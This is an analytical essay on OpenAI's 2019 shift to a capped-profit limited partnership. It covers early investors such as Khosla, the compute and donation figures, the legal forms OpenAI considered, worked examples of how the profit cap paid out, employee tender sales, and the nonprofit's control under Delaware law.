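Khosla described the deal years later to Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*. His firm put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, for about 5 per cent, which was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years. He sent his own investors a letter of apology, the only one in the firm's history, admitting that the deal looked "foolhardy" and saying he was "doing it anyway". Lazarus describes the recipient as a nonprofit, but Khosla must have bought into the partnership, since the nonprofit had no shares to sell.

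Khosla's "5 per cent at a $1 billion valuation" was subject to the profit cap, which at 100 times would have limited his firm to $5 billion. An ordinary 5 per cent shareholding has no such limit.

Khosla told Lazarus that Google and the Chinese company Baidu were racing ahead in AI, and that he did not want Chinese AI to dominate the West. He also said that Musk had wanted OpenAI as a "private fiefdom". He was speaking in 2026, when the stake was probably worth billions, and investors tend to remember their best decisions as bold ones. The apology letter is better evidence of how risky the deal seemed at the time, if he remembers it accurately.

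The letter also shows why some investors would have difficulty following the purple box's advice to think of their money as a donation. Hoffman's foundation existed to give money away, so it could take the advice almost literally. Khosla was investing money that other people had given him to earn a return. He could accept a high chance of losing all of it, as venture capitalists often do, but only because the possible gain was large enough to justify the risk. For a fund like his, a cap of 100 times the investment was a reason to invest.

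Khosla's account covers a single $50 million cheque, not the whole round. Zilis had expected most of the money to come from Hoffman. If it did, the round must have exceeded $100 million, but her forecast was nearly a year old by the time of the announcement, and the plans may have changed.

Khosla's $50 million investment supports the founders' claim that people were more willing to invest than to donate. It was more than OpenAI's entire income for 2017 and equal to over a third of all the donations OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020. However, it was only 0.5 per cent of the $10 billion the founders thought they needed. Venture capital on this scale could pay for a few years of research, but the full plan required a backer with far more money. Microsoft became that backer in July 2019.

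### What donors and staff knew before the announcement

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that talks about the change had lasted over a year. They would therefore have begun by the beginning of 2018, which is consistent with Brockman's January email. The staff had a personal stake in the outcome because most of them would soon work for the new company and could earn a share of its profits.

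Much less evidence has emerged about the donors. Hoffman knew of the plan because he was helping to finance it. The trial exhibits document Musk's knowledge in detail, since the lawsuit depended on it, but they contain little about what OpenAI told the smaller donors whose gifts had paid for its early research.

OpenAI says it offered Musk equity in the partnership several times and that he declined. The best evidence is a text exchange from October 2022, well before the lawsuit. After reading that OpenAI was worth $20 billion, Musk texted Altman that he had provided almost all of its early funding and called the valuation "a bait and switch". Altman replied that "we offered you equity when we established the cap profit", that Musk had not wanted it, and that the offer was still open. Musk agreed to talk and, in the messages made public, did not dispute that he had turned it down.

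It is less clear who made the original offer. Before answering Musk, Altman discussed it by text with Zilis, and each seems to have thought the other had raised it with Musk. Zilis remembered that Musk had declined.

In early March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Zilis then pointed out the passage stating that Musk had left the nonprofit's board in February 2018 and was not involved with OpenAI LP. The day before publication, Altman texted Musk to check the wording again. According to OpenAI, Musk's only comment was to ask Altman to "be explicit" that Musk had no financial interest in OpenAI's "for-profit arm". The published post described him as "not formally involved" with the partnership, which is vaguer than he had asked for.

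OpenAI treats the request as proof that Musk knew about the company and accepted it. He certainly knew, because he referred to OpenAI's "for-profit arm" and wanted the public to know that he had no financial interest in it. Whether he approved is less clear, because people also ask for such statements to distance themselves from something. He raised no objection at the time and kept paying the nonprofit's rent for another year and a half.

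## The reasons OpenAI gave in March 2019

Brockman and Sutskever wrote in their announcement of 11 March 2019 that the most dramatic AI systems "use the most computational power", so OpenAI had decided to grow much faster than its founders had planned. It would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, attracting and keeping talented people, and building AI supercomputers. OpenAI wanted to raise that capital while still serving its mission. The two men knew of "no pre-existing legal structure" that struck the right balance, so OpenAI created a hybrid, the capped-profit company.

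OpenAI did not write in the post that donations would fall short, though the rest of its reasoning makes little sense otherwise. TechCrunch read the post that day as an admission that OpenAI was unlikely to raise the money as a nonprofit. In its 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI told the court outright that by 2017 it clearly needed more capital than charitable donations alone could supply.

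### Computing power

OpenAI had published its main evidence on computing ten months before the announcement. *AI and compute* (2018) found that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's Law for computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold.

They measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second, kept up for a whole day. Where a research paper gave enough detail, they counted the calculations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, by the training time and by a guess at how much of the chips' capacity the software really used, usually a third. The worked examples, under the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, include AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012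 that ran on two graphics cards for five to six days:

2 cards × 0.00158 petaflops × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Multiplying by 300,000 gives about 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero, the program DeepMind used to master the board game Go in 2017. OpenAI hoped its estimates were accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with 300,000-fold growth.

The researchers believed that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy. The computing used in such runs had been growing about tenfold a year. If the cost had risen at the same rate, a $5 million machine in 2018 would have become a $5 billion one in 2021. That is a crude upper estimate, because the chips needed for the same work get cheaper and a laboratory can reuse them for many runs. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but not soon, since the world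 was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware. Even so, a laboratory that spent about $50 million in 2018 could sincerely expect to need billions.

The study has a weakness as an argument for spending more on computing. The researchers picked well-known results that had used a lot of computing power for their time, so their trend describes how much the leading laboratories used and cannot prove that it produced the results. They also listed important work that had needed very little, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. That work took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. A laboratory with a modest budget could still have the best idea of the year but could not build the largest version of it, and OpenAI wanted to do both. On the day of the announcement, Sutskever wrote on Reddit that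 OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without "massively increasing our compute investment".

GPT-3 later bore this out, though the 17,000-fold increase in computing over GPT-1 that OpenAI cited in court overstates the case. At the rate in *AI and compute*, computing would have grown about 130-fold in the two years between the models. The difference arises largely because GPT-1 was small by 2018 standards, so the comparison reflects OpenAI's own growth more than the field's. But OpenAI's own growth is what matters for judging the announcement. Within fifteen months of saying it would spend heavily on computing, it had trained a model far beyond what the charity could have paid for.

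### Donations

By the end of 2018, three years after its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, OpenAI had received $96.9 million. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database page compiled from the charity's tax returns, gives these figures in millions of dollars:

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
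| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |

The charity's spending fell in 2019 because most of the staff and their work moved to the partnership.

Donations grew by 50 per cent between 2017 and 2018, while spending grew by 80 per cent. The charity finished 2018 with enough net assets to cover about two weeks of spending at that year's rate. Its total assets, before subtracting what it owed, were $25.9 million, or six months' spending. That December, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years. He must have been counting money the charity did not yet hold, either from investors or from donors who had not yet paid.

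About 13 per cent of the $1 billion had arrived by the end of 2020. This is limited evidence against relying on donations, because OpenAI had said in 2015 that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years. If donations had kept growing by half each year after 2018, the total would have passed $1 billion in 2023. But the founders expected to have spent far more than that by then, and their largest donor had left. OpenAI later said that even the full $1 billion would have been much too little, because computing would cost billions every year.

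In STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a talk at Stanford, a speaker from OpenAI gave the simplest explanation, that a nonprofit's donors do not get their money back. This fits what Brockman had heard from potential backers in January 2018.

Altman went further in October 2019, telling a conference that OpenAI would need more capital "than any non-profit has ever raised, probably", as Vanian reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019). Vanian compared this with the United Way, which says it raises $4.6 billion every year. The founders' estimate of $10 billion was a little over two years of that income, so either Altman was exaggerating or his estimate had grown. The United Way is also a poor guide to what a research laboratory could raise, because OpenAI had relied on a few rich people and had no mass of small donors to replace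 them.

### Salaries and equity

OpenAI's tax returns suggest that the nonprofit could afford to pay its researchers well. In 2016 it paid Sutskever $1.9 million and Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist, $808,243. John Schulman, a senior researcher, earned $718,728 in 2017 and $541,667 in 2018. By 2018 Sutskever's pay had fallen to $175,000, the same as Brockman's.

Rival employers offered higher pay than OpenAI. Sutskever said he had turned down offers worth "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted, according to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at a large technology company, partly in stock. OpenAI employed 52 people in 2016 and spent a little over $7 million on their pay and benefits, an average of about $140,000 each.

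Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the new company could attract employees with "startup-like equity", which OpenAI Nonprofit, as a charity, could not offer. Weiss (2026) explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that a young company can pay less than the market rate because its shares might one day be worth a great deal. OpenAI Nonprofit could raise salaries, but it had to compete in cash alone against employers who could offer both cash and shares.

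Staff pay explains much less of the need for billions of dollars. The nonprofit's salaries fell from about $14.6 million in 2017 to $13.2 million in 2018, while its total spending rose by almost $23 million. Brockman had hoped to employ 900 people by the end of 2020. At $500,000 each, they would have cost $450 million a year, a huge sum for a charity of this size but well short of a billion. OpenAI's case for raising capital rested mainly on computing, and it wanted to offer equity because it was competing for staff. A company that could issue equity would meet both needs.

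### Which legal forms were available

Brockman and Sutskever did not name the existing legal structures they had considered or say why they rejected them, though at least four alternatives existed.

A charity that licensed its technology would have kept complete control and owed nothing to investors. But OpenAI had never earned money this way, and its tax returns for 2016 to 2018 record no royalties or income from services. Licensing would also have brought in money too late, since OpenAI had to buy computing power before it had anything valuable to license. Loans could have covered the gap only if someone had been willing to lend to a charity with $2.2 million in net assets. A laboratory that depends on licence fees also has to build what customers want, which OpenAI said it was not ready to do.

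Public funding would have kept private owners out altogether. In one of his 2017 plans, Brockman had imagined OpenAI becoming a government project. In a later addendum to *AI and compute*, OpenAI urged policymakers to consider spending more on academic AI research because some of it was becoming expensive. OpenAI did not mention public money for itself in the announcement. A government that paid billions towards AGI would probably have wanted a say in how the laboratory used it, and the founders had already turned down one backer over control.

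An ordinary corporation would have made raising capital easiest. Venture investors know the form well, and Weiss notes that most startups use nearly identical paperwork. The nonprofit could have owned shares with most of the votes. But investors would normally expect no cap on their returns, and each new funding round would reduce the nonprofit's stake. The directors would also owe their duties to the shareholders, which was close to Sutskever's objection in 2017.

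Weiss thinks that companies like OpenAI exaggerate this last danger. Directors of a Delaware corporation may spend money on safety if they believe that unsafe products are bad for business in the long run, and courts rarely question such a judgment. Such suits are also rare among startups, where investors worry about their reputations. Some scholars even call the duty to shareholders unenforceable in practice, unless directors openly admit to putting others first.

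In the announcement, OpenAI said that its obligation to the Charter came first, even if investors lost everything, and that it would merge with a "value-aligned organization" for "reduced or zero payouts". Directors selling an ordinary company for cash may have a duty to get shareholders the best price, and Weiss observes that considering anyone else's interests is then generally inappropriate. An ordinary corporation could have been cautious about safety, but it would therefore have struggled to keep the Charter's promise to stop competing.

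The public benefit corporation (PBC) is the hardest alternative for OpenAI to dismiss. Delaware already had this form, and Musk had registered one for the founders in 2017. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2019) called it "one of the hottest developments" in corporate law, but investors had little experience of it. According to figures Weiss cites from the study, PBCs received 707 investments between 2013 and 2019, while venture capital firms made 50,000 investments in companies of all kinds. Dorff and colleagues expected PBC investment to stay mostly in small, new firms for some time. Directors also had few court cases from which to judge how far the law would protect them.

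But the rarity of PBCs doesn't mean they were hard to finance. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, examined every Delaware PBC and found that they raised venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations, partly because some investors wanted to support a social purpose. Nobody had that result in 2019, and companies that choose the form may differ from others in ways that attract investors anyway. Still, it doesn't support the idea that PBC status would have deterred investors. OpenAI itself later wrote, in *Why OpenAI’s Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission* (December 2024), that becoming a PBC would let it raise capital "with conventional terms".

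As a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI would have had less freedom to put its mission first, because a PBC's directors must balance profit against purpose. In practice that duty restricts directors less than its wording suggests, because courts uphold a director's decision if it is informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve it. A merger that left investors with nothing might not meet even that lenient standard.

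A nonprofit can control a public benefit corporation (PBC) by owning its controlling votes or having the right to appoint its board, so nonprofit control did not require a new kind of entity. OpenAI has used this basic arrangement since October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the present company as a PBC under the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, though critics dispute how much control the Foundation really has.

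The profit cap did not require a partnership either. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to a fixed sum when the company is sold. Weiss points out that their gains are unlimited only because they can convert these shares into common shares. A corporation could presumably have capped its investors' profits by selling them preferred shares without that right.

OpenAI was therefore correct that no unmodified standard legal form would raise private capital, limit what investors could earn and put a charitable mission ahead of them. But it could have achieved most of this by adapting a corporation, just as it adapted a limited partnership, another standard form. The partnership had the added advantage of letting OpenAI rewrite the duties that managers owe to investors.

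That freedom made it harder to raise capital. A partnership normally pays no tax itself and passes its profits and losses on to its owners' tax returns. Weiss lists the drawbacks of this treatment for limited liability companies, which are taxed the same way. It can create tax filings for the pension funds and endowments that invest in a venture firm, it rules out a tax break that startup shareholders value, and it complicates giving equity to staff. Only about 6 per cent of American startups were limited liability companies in those years. So in 2019 OpenAI chose a form that investors found less convenient than the alternatives. That suggests it was sincere about its mission, since a company that only wanted money would have picked something simpler.

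### What would stay the same, and how investors would be repaid

OpenAI said its "day-to-day work is not changing". Its roughly 100 employees would continue in three groups, which worked on extending what AI systems could do, keeping those systems aligned with human values, and policy. They would follow the nonprofit's existing research plan, but faster and on a larger scale. The nonprofit would govern the company, host policy work and run educational programmes for people entering the field.

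OpenAI also thought that, for the time being, it would create more value by inventing new AI technology than by making "commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to produce a return. It limited the statement about products to the present with the word "Today", and elsewhere in the post it reserved the right to change its arrangements as the world changed. By the summer of 2020 it was offering developers access to its models.

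Altman was franker in person at an event that spring, when the journalist Connie Loizos asked him how OpenAI planned to make money, and whether it would license its technology or adapt its algorithms for paying clients. According to the AI Now Institute (2024), he replied that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no plans for any, and that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". He had made investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". The audience laughed, although Altman was serious.

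Altman's reply to Loizos is less absurd than it sounds if one accepts OpenAI's premise. A system that could outperform people at most economically valuable work should be able to do a business strategist's work, and its owner would have many ways to earn money. Investors who doubted the premise had no other plan to rely on. Altman's August 2018 email to Musk had allowed for "something valuable" short of AGI, but neither the announcement nor the reply to Loizos explained how OpenAI would repay investors in that case.

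With no revenue in prospect, OpenAI would depend on outside capital until it reached its goal, which strengthens the argument for having investors. But without a revenue plan, it had no profit forecast from which to derive its limit on their returns of 100 times the investment, so the argument for that particular limit is weaker. In the announcement, OpenAI called the figure "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and showed no calculation. Weiss explains that venture funds rely on a few very large gains, so a low cap might have driven them away. That supports a high cap but not a specific number, and TechCrunch thought that 10 or 20 times might have served many of the same goals.

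OpenAI said it wanted some cap on returns because, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. This reasoning assumes that a single company might capture an enormous share of the gains from AGI. In a May 2025 letter quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI’s plans to retain nonprofit*, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort".

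## How the profit cap worked

Before investing in OpenAI LP, each limited partner agreed to a limit on the total the partnership would pay them. OpenAI negotiated this profit cap "in advance on a per-limited partner basis", so two investors could have different caps. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to offer later investors a lower multiple, because they would take less risk once the research had progressed. The nonprofit owned whatever remained after the partners had received their maximum.

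For a single investor, the rule was:

payout = the smaller of (share of distributions) and (cap × investment)

Distributions are the cash that the partnership pays out to its owners. Reinvested profit and increases in the company's value do not count toward the cap. An investor collects their percentage of each distribution until the total they have received reaches the cap. After that, they have no further claim, however much OpenAI earns.

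The cap seems to have covered the whole payout, including the return of the original investment. An exhibit in Musk's lawsuit lists early investors, among them the University of Michigan's endowment, which invested $20 million. The endowment's stake had a "target redemption value" of $2 billion, 100 times its investment, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI before ChatGPT*. An investor who reached the cap would therefore have made a profit of 99 times their investment.

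The exhibit also lists $50 million from Khosla Ventures, $50 million from Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, $10 million from a Y Combinator fund and $3 million from the trust of Paul Buchheit, an early Google engineer. Michigan's money brings the total to $133 million, about as much as OpenAI Nonprofit collected in donations from 2016 to 2020. With a cap of 100 times their investment, these five investors could receive up to $13.3 billion in total. Zilis had expected Hoffman to supply most of the round, but his foundation put in only as much as Khosla did.

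### A worked example

Khosla's firm had paid $50 million for about 5 per cent of a partnership valued at $1 billion. Its ceiling was 100 times that investment, or $5 billion. If it collected 5 per cent of every distribution, it would reach that ceiling when the partnership had paid out $100 billion in total.

Later investors would normally reduce Khosla's percentage, because they would also want a share of the distributions. If they halved it to 2.5 per cent before the partnership had paid anyone, his cap would still be $5 billion, but the partnership would have to distribute $200 billion before he reached it. A cap of 10 times would divide all these dollar amounts by ten.

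| Khosla's share | Cap | Most Khosla can receive | Total distributions when Khosla reaches the cap and the residual begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 times | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| 2.5% | 100 times | $5 billion | $200 billion |
| 5% | 10 times | $500 million | $10 billion |
| 2.5% | 10 times | $500 million | $20 billion |

The residual in the last column depends on everyone's cap, so it is calculated as if all the other partners, including employees, reach theirs at the same time as Khosla. On that assumption, if the partnership distributed $150 billion and Khosla still held 5 per cent, the nonprofit would receive $50 billion with a cap of 100 times and $140 billion with a cap of 10 times.

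The nonprofit had to wait for payouts to reach the sum of everyone's ceilings in dollars, so a lower multiple for later investors would not necessarily get it money sooner. Later investors usually put in more, and $10 billion invested with a cap of 10 times has the same $100 billion ceiling as $1 billion invested with a cap of 100 times.

### The order of payment

The partners had different terms, so some would have reached their caps before others. A capped partner's share of later distributions could then have gone straight to the nonprofit, or to the remaining partners until they reached their caps too. OpenAI announced that "any excess returns" would go to the nonprofit, which is compatible with both arrangements.

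The judge in Musk's lawsuit described the version less generous to the nonprofit. In a January 2026 ruling, available as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she wrote that the partnership had set its profit cap "north of $250 billion" and had to meet it before sharing residual returns with the nonprofit. The figure must be the total for all partners, since no single investor had a cap close to it.

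The difference could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Suppose later investors pay $1 billion for half of all distributions, with a cap of 20 times their investment, the multiple Microsoft accepted in July 2019. They reach their $20 billion cap once the partnership has distributed $40 billion. If their half then goes to the nonprofit, Khosla reaches his cap when total distributions reach $200 billion, and the nonprofit has received $80 billion by then. If their half goes to the other partners instead, Khosla reaches his cap when total distributions reach $120 billion, and the nonprofit has received nothing by then.

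The judge took the $250 billion figure from a witness who testified on OpenAI's behalf and placed it in her account of March 2019, but it fits 2023 much better. At a $1 billion valuation, a cap of 100 times on every share in the partnership comes to only $100 billion. By January 2023, according to documents obtained by Fortune (2023), Microsoft could make up to $92 billion, and the venture capitalists then buying employees' shares could make up to $150 billion. Adding $13.3 billion for the five early investors gives $255 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but the total very likely grew as OpenAI raised more money.

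The same documents show that the 2023 investors would be paid in a set order, not just by percentage. "First close partners" would recover their original investment first, and then 75 per cent of profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its own. Fortune could not tell whether the first close partners were Khosla and Hoffman's foundation or some later group. Michigan ranked ahead of Microsoft in the payout order, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026), which suggests that the first close partners were the first-round investors. Khosla's steady 5 per cent in the example is therefore a simplification. The order of payment affected how soon investors would be paid but did not change the cap on their returns.

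### Common misunderstandings

The cap limited what OpenAI paid out to investors and did not directly affect the company's valuation. Sherwood News explained that investors had a right to part of the for-profit company's profits rather than ordinary shares. By late 2024 OpenAI's valuation had reached $157 billion, more than 150 times the valuation at which Khosla invested. But a valuation is an estimate of future payouts, and the cap applied only to payouts already made, so the increase did not mean that he had received 100 times his money or that the nonprofit was now owed anything.

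The cap limited what a single stake was worth. Five per cent of $157 billion is $7.85 billion, but nobody should pay that much for a right to receive at most $5 billion. Multiplying an early investor's percentage by the latest valuation could therefore overstate the stake's value, even before accounting for later investors' shares.

In May 2026, news coverage of Michigan's investment made a related mistake by treating the old cap as the value of the stake. The Next Web reported that the stake was "now worth two billion", and Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* gave the same sum as its estimated worth when OpenAI sells shares to the public. Under the 2019 rule, $2 billion was the most the university could have received, 100 times its $20 million investment. But OpenAI had dropped the caps in its October 2025 restructuring, which Transformer's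 *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* covered under the heading "Uncapped returns". The stake's current value depends on how many shares Michigan received in exchange, and could be well above or below $2 billion.

People also often mistakenly treat 100 times as the cap for everyone. TechCrunch's March 2019 explanation began by applying the figure to "any investment" in the partnership, although it added further down that future rounds would get a smaller multiple. Microsoft agreed to a cap of 20 times only four months later. The company had a collection of private contracts, each with its own limit, but the phrase "capped-profit company" encourages the mistake by suggesting a single limit on its profits.

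OpenAI did not promise investors a return of 100 times their investment. OpenAI (2023) kept the term sheet's warning that it "may never make a profit" in the operating agreement for the company that succeeded the partnership.

### Employees and the sale of their interests

OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would also cap employees' returns, but gave no figure. Employees had not invested any money, so a cap set as a multiple needed a different starting value. Instead of the shares or share options that most technology companies give, OpenAI gave its staff "profit participation units", a right to part of its future profits. In later years, people comparing job offers described a cap of 10 times a unit's value on the day the employee received it. On those terms, $2 million of units could never pay more than $20 million. It is unclear whether this limit already applied in 2019.

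If it did, the staff had a much tighter cap than the first investors. That would be defensible, since employees also earned salaries and did not risk their savings. But it would give employees whose units had risen almost tenfold a reason to sell quickly, because by holding on they could gain little more and would risk a loss.

Employees could not rely on distributions, since OpenAI was losing money. They sold their units to outside investors in company-organised sales known as tender offers. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, described one that OpenAI negotiated alongside its talks with Microsoft about a multibillion-dollar investment. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees were preparing to sell up to $1.6 billion of their holdings, an average of up to $4 million each, to the Japanese company SoftBank, according to Fortune (2024). SoftBank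 offered $210 a share, and only for holdings that employees had received more than two years earlier. Fortune called these holdings "restricted stock units", the usual term for shares that a company promises its staff, but Sherwood News reported that OpenAI gave profit units instead.

These sales let employees become rich before OpenAI had made any profit. The buyers supplied the money, so the sales did not reduce the amount OpenAI had to pay out before the nonprofit received its residual. A sale could even increase that amount, depending on how OpenAI set the buyer's cap. Suppose an employee receives a unit worth $1 with a cap of $10, and later sells it for $8. If the buyer takes over the old cap, the nonprofit loses nothing. If the buyer gets a new cap of 10 times the purchase price, the cap on that unit rises to $80, and OpenAI must pay out $70 more before the nonprofit receives anything.

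Venture capitalists could make $150 billion from the 2023 sale, which is more than the cap on the entire partnership would be at 100 times its 2019 valuation. New caps for the buyers would explain this, but OpenAI may also have issued many units at higher valuations after 2019.

### Was 100 times a real limit?

A cap of 100 times the investment would have reduced the gains from some of the best venture investments in history. At first sight, this suggests that some of the first critics were wrong to think the cap was so high that it limited investors in name only. Peter Thiel put $500,000 into Facebook in 2004 and made more than $1 billion, over 2,000 times his investment. The venture firms Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins each invested about $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and each had a stake worth around $2 billion, about 160 times as much, when Google went public five years later. The cap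 would not have affected Sequoia's roughly $60 million investment in WhatsApp, which returned about 50 times the money and is still one of the most celebrated deals in the business.

But those investors bought in when the companies were cheap. Facebook was worth about $5 million when Thiel invested, and Google about $100 million in 1999. OpenAI started at $1 billion. To return 100 times that, the partnership would have had to distribute $100 billion in cash, plus later investors' share. By comparison, Apple's profit in its 2019 financial year was about $55 billion. For an ordinary startup valued at $1 billion, a cap of 100 times would almost never limit investors' returns.

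OpenAI hoped to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. If it owed them $100 billion, that could mean creating $10 trillion, and if it distributed all of that in cash, 99 per cent would go to the nonprofit. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, summarised the argument as a claim that success would bring in far more than a 100-fold return. That is stronger than what OpenAI wrote, which was about value, "monetary or otherwise". Much of the value of a new technology goes to the people who use it, and the nonprofit could claim only cash that the company had earned and chosen to pay out.

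The choice between 10 and 100 times mattered most if OpenAI succeeded on a smaller scale. Using the 2019 valuation and giving every partner the same multiple, the nonprofit would receive:

| Total distributions | Cap of 100 times | Cap of 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $100 billion | nothing | $90 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $990 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $9.99 trillion |

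If OpenAI built AGI and earned trillions, the nonprofit would get nearly everything whether investors' returns were capped at 10 or 100 times their investment. If OpenAI became a very successful technology company without building AGI, the 100-times cap could leave the nonprofit with nothing, while a 10-times cap would have made it one of the world's richest charities.

A profit cap that rarely applies can still cost investors much of their expected return. Suppose an investor expects a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, a 9 per cent chance of making 10 times the investment, a 0.9 per cent chance of 100 times and a 0.1 per cent chance of 10,000 times. Without a cap, the average return is 11.8 times the investment, and 10 of that comes from the one-in-a-thousand outcome. With a cap of 100 times, the average falls to 1.9. The cap makes no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000 but removes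 more than four-fifths of the expected return. These probabilities are invented, but they show why OpenAI and its critics could view the same cap so differently. People who thought enormous profits were possible could see it as a large concession by investors, while people who dismissed that possibility could see it as no concession at all.

Investors also had to allow for the risk and the wait. Take the simplest case, in which OpenAI either pays the full cap or pays nothing, and suppose that an investor wants the equivalent of 10 per cent a year on average. The investment breaks even when

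chance of success × cap = 1.10 multiplied by itself once for each year of waiting

which requires these chances of success:

| Cap | Payment after 10 years | Payment after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| 20 times | 13% | 34% |
| 10 times | 26% | 67% |

This is the best argument for a high cap. Khosla told Lazarus that he had apologised to his own investors for the deal. He probably didn't think OpenAI had a 26 per cent chance of paying out in full, but he might well have believed it had a 3 per cent chance. The calculation leaves out partial successes, and including them would make a lower cap easier to accept. It also doesn't show that investors needed a cap as high as 100 times their investment. Microsoft soon accepted a cap of 20 times, although it received other things for its money, including the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

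The cap was also a fixed number of dollars, so it was worth less the longer investors waited to be paid. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, $5 billion paid after 10 years is worth about $1.9 billion at the time of the investment, or 39 times what Khosla put in. After 20 years it is worth about $740 million, or 15 times. Microsoft's 2023 agreement addressed this by raising its newest cap by 20 per cent a year from January 2025, according to the order on FindLaw.

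OpenAI's later growth is the strongest evidence that the cap could have mattered. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, about 850 times the 2019 figure. Even if later investment had diluted Khosla's stake to an eighth of its original percentage, it would have been worth more than 100 times the $50 million he put in. But the 2026 investors were buying uncapped shares and would presumably have paid less for capped ones. OpenAI was also still losing $14 billion a year, according to The Next Web, so it had no profits to pay out.

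## Who controlled the partnership and who could vote

The profit caps limited how much money investors and employees could take out of OpenAI LP. Other terms kept both groups from running it.

The charity, OpenAI, Inc., and its board of directors controlled the partnership through OpenAI GP, L.L.C., a small company that the charity wholly owned. This company was the general partner and therefore managed the partnership. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 describes this structure. In its 2025 court filing, OpenAI confirmed that it had formed the general partner and the partnership on the same day, and admitted Musk's claim that the partnership was originally named SummerSafe, L.P.

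OpenAI's announcement called the nonprofit the general partner, but that role belonged to a limited liability company between the nonprofit and the partnership. The company probably existed to protect the nonprofit from the partnership's debts. If the nonprofit had been the general partner itself, the partnership's creditors could have pursued its donations. Under this arrangement, they could normally reach only what the company owned.

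According to a later tax return quoted on Impala's page *OpenAI Inc*, the nonprofit also held a limited partnership interest, the same kind of passive stake that investors and employees had. That interest gave it a claim to money, but its power came from owning the general partner, so it could control the business without a right to most of the profits.

The nonprofit could probably claim no more than 50 per cent of future profits, according to Rose Chan Loui, who directs a UCLA programme on nonprofit law. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, she based this inference on a tax return in which OpenAI reported no "controlled entities". Under the tax code, a charity controls a partnership only if it has more than half of the profits or capital. OpenAI had given the same answer in its 2020 return. The answer is hard to interpret, though, because a right to the profits left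 after everyone else reaches their caps doesn't translate into a fixed percentage.

### How Delaware law let the mission come first

Under Delaware's default rules, OpenAI's investors could have sued if the nonprofit had held back a profitable system because it seemed unsafe. But section 17-1101 of the Delaware Code lets partners expand, restrict or eliminate the duties they owe one another, including fiduciary duties. They can eliminate every duty except the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one side from exploiting gaps in the contract to deprive the other of what both had plainly agreed.

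Delaware gives corporations much less freedom. A corporation can protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty to the company or its shareholders.

OpenAI twice used the partnership's freedom to define fiduciary duties. Under the August 2018 term sheet, the nonprofit's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit alone. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI added that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. Investors therefore accepted a duty to the mission in place of one that would have protected them.

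The directors still owed duties to the charity, and the partners could not waive them. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty" to advance its goals and protect its assets. Favouring investors over the mission would have broken that duty, and directors who put the mission first could cite a contract the investors had signed.

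This arrangement was weak because the mission's priority came from a contract, which the parties could change. In a follow-up to its open letter, Not For Private Gain quoted the same ranking of mission above profit from the successor company's operating agreement, which was still a private agreement. The duty to the Charter also had no obvious enforcer. The limited partners had signed the agreement, but few investors would sue to enforce a term that could reduce their returns.

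### Why tax law favoured control by the charity

Federal tax law gave OpenAI another reason to keep the nonprofit in charge, because a charity that hands its work to a business run for investors can lose its tax exemption.

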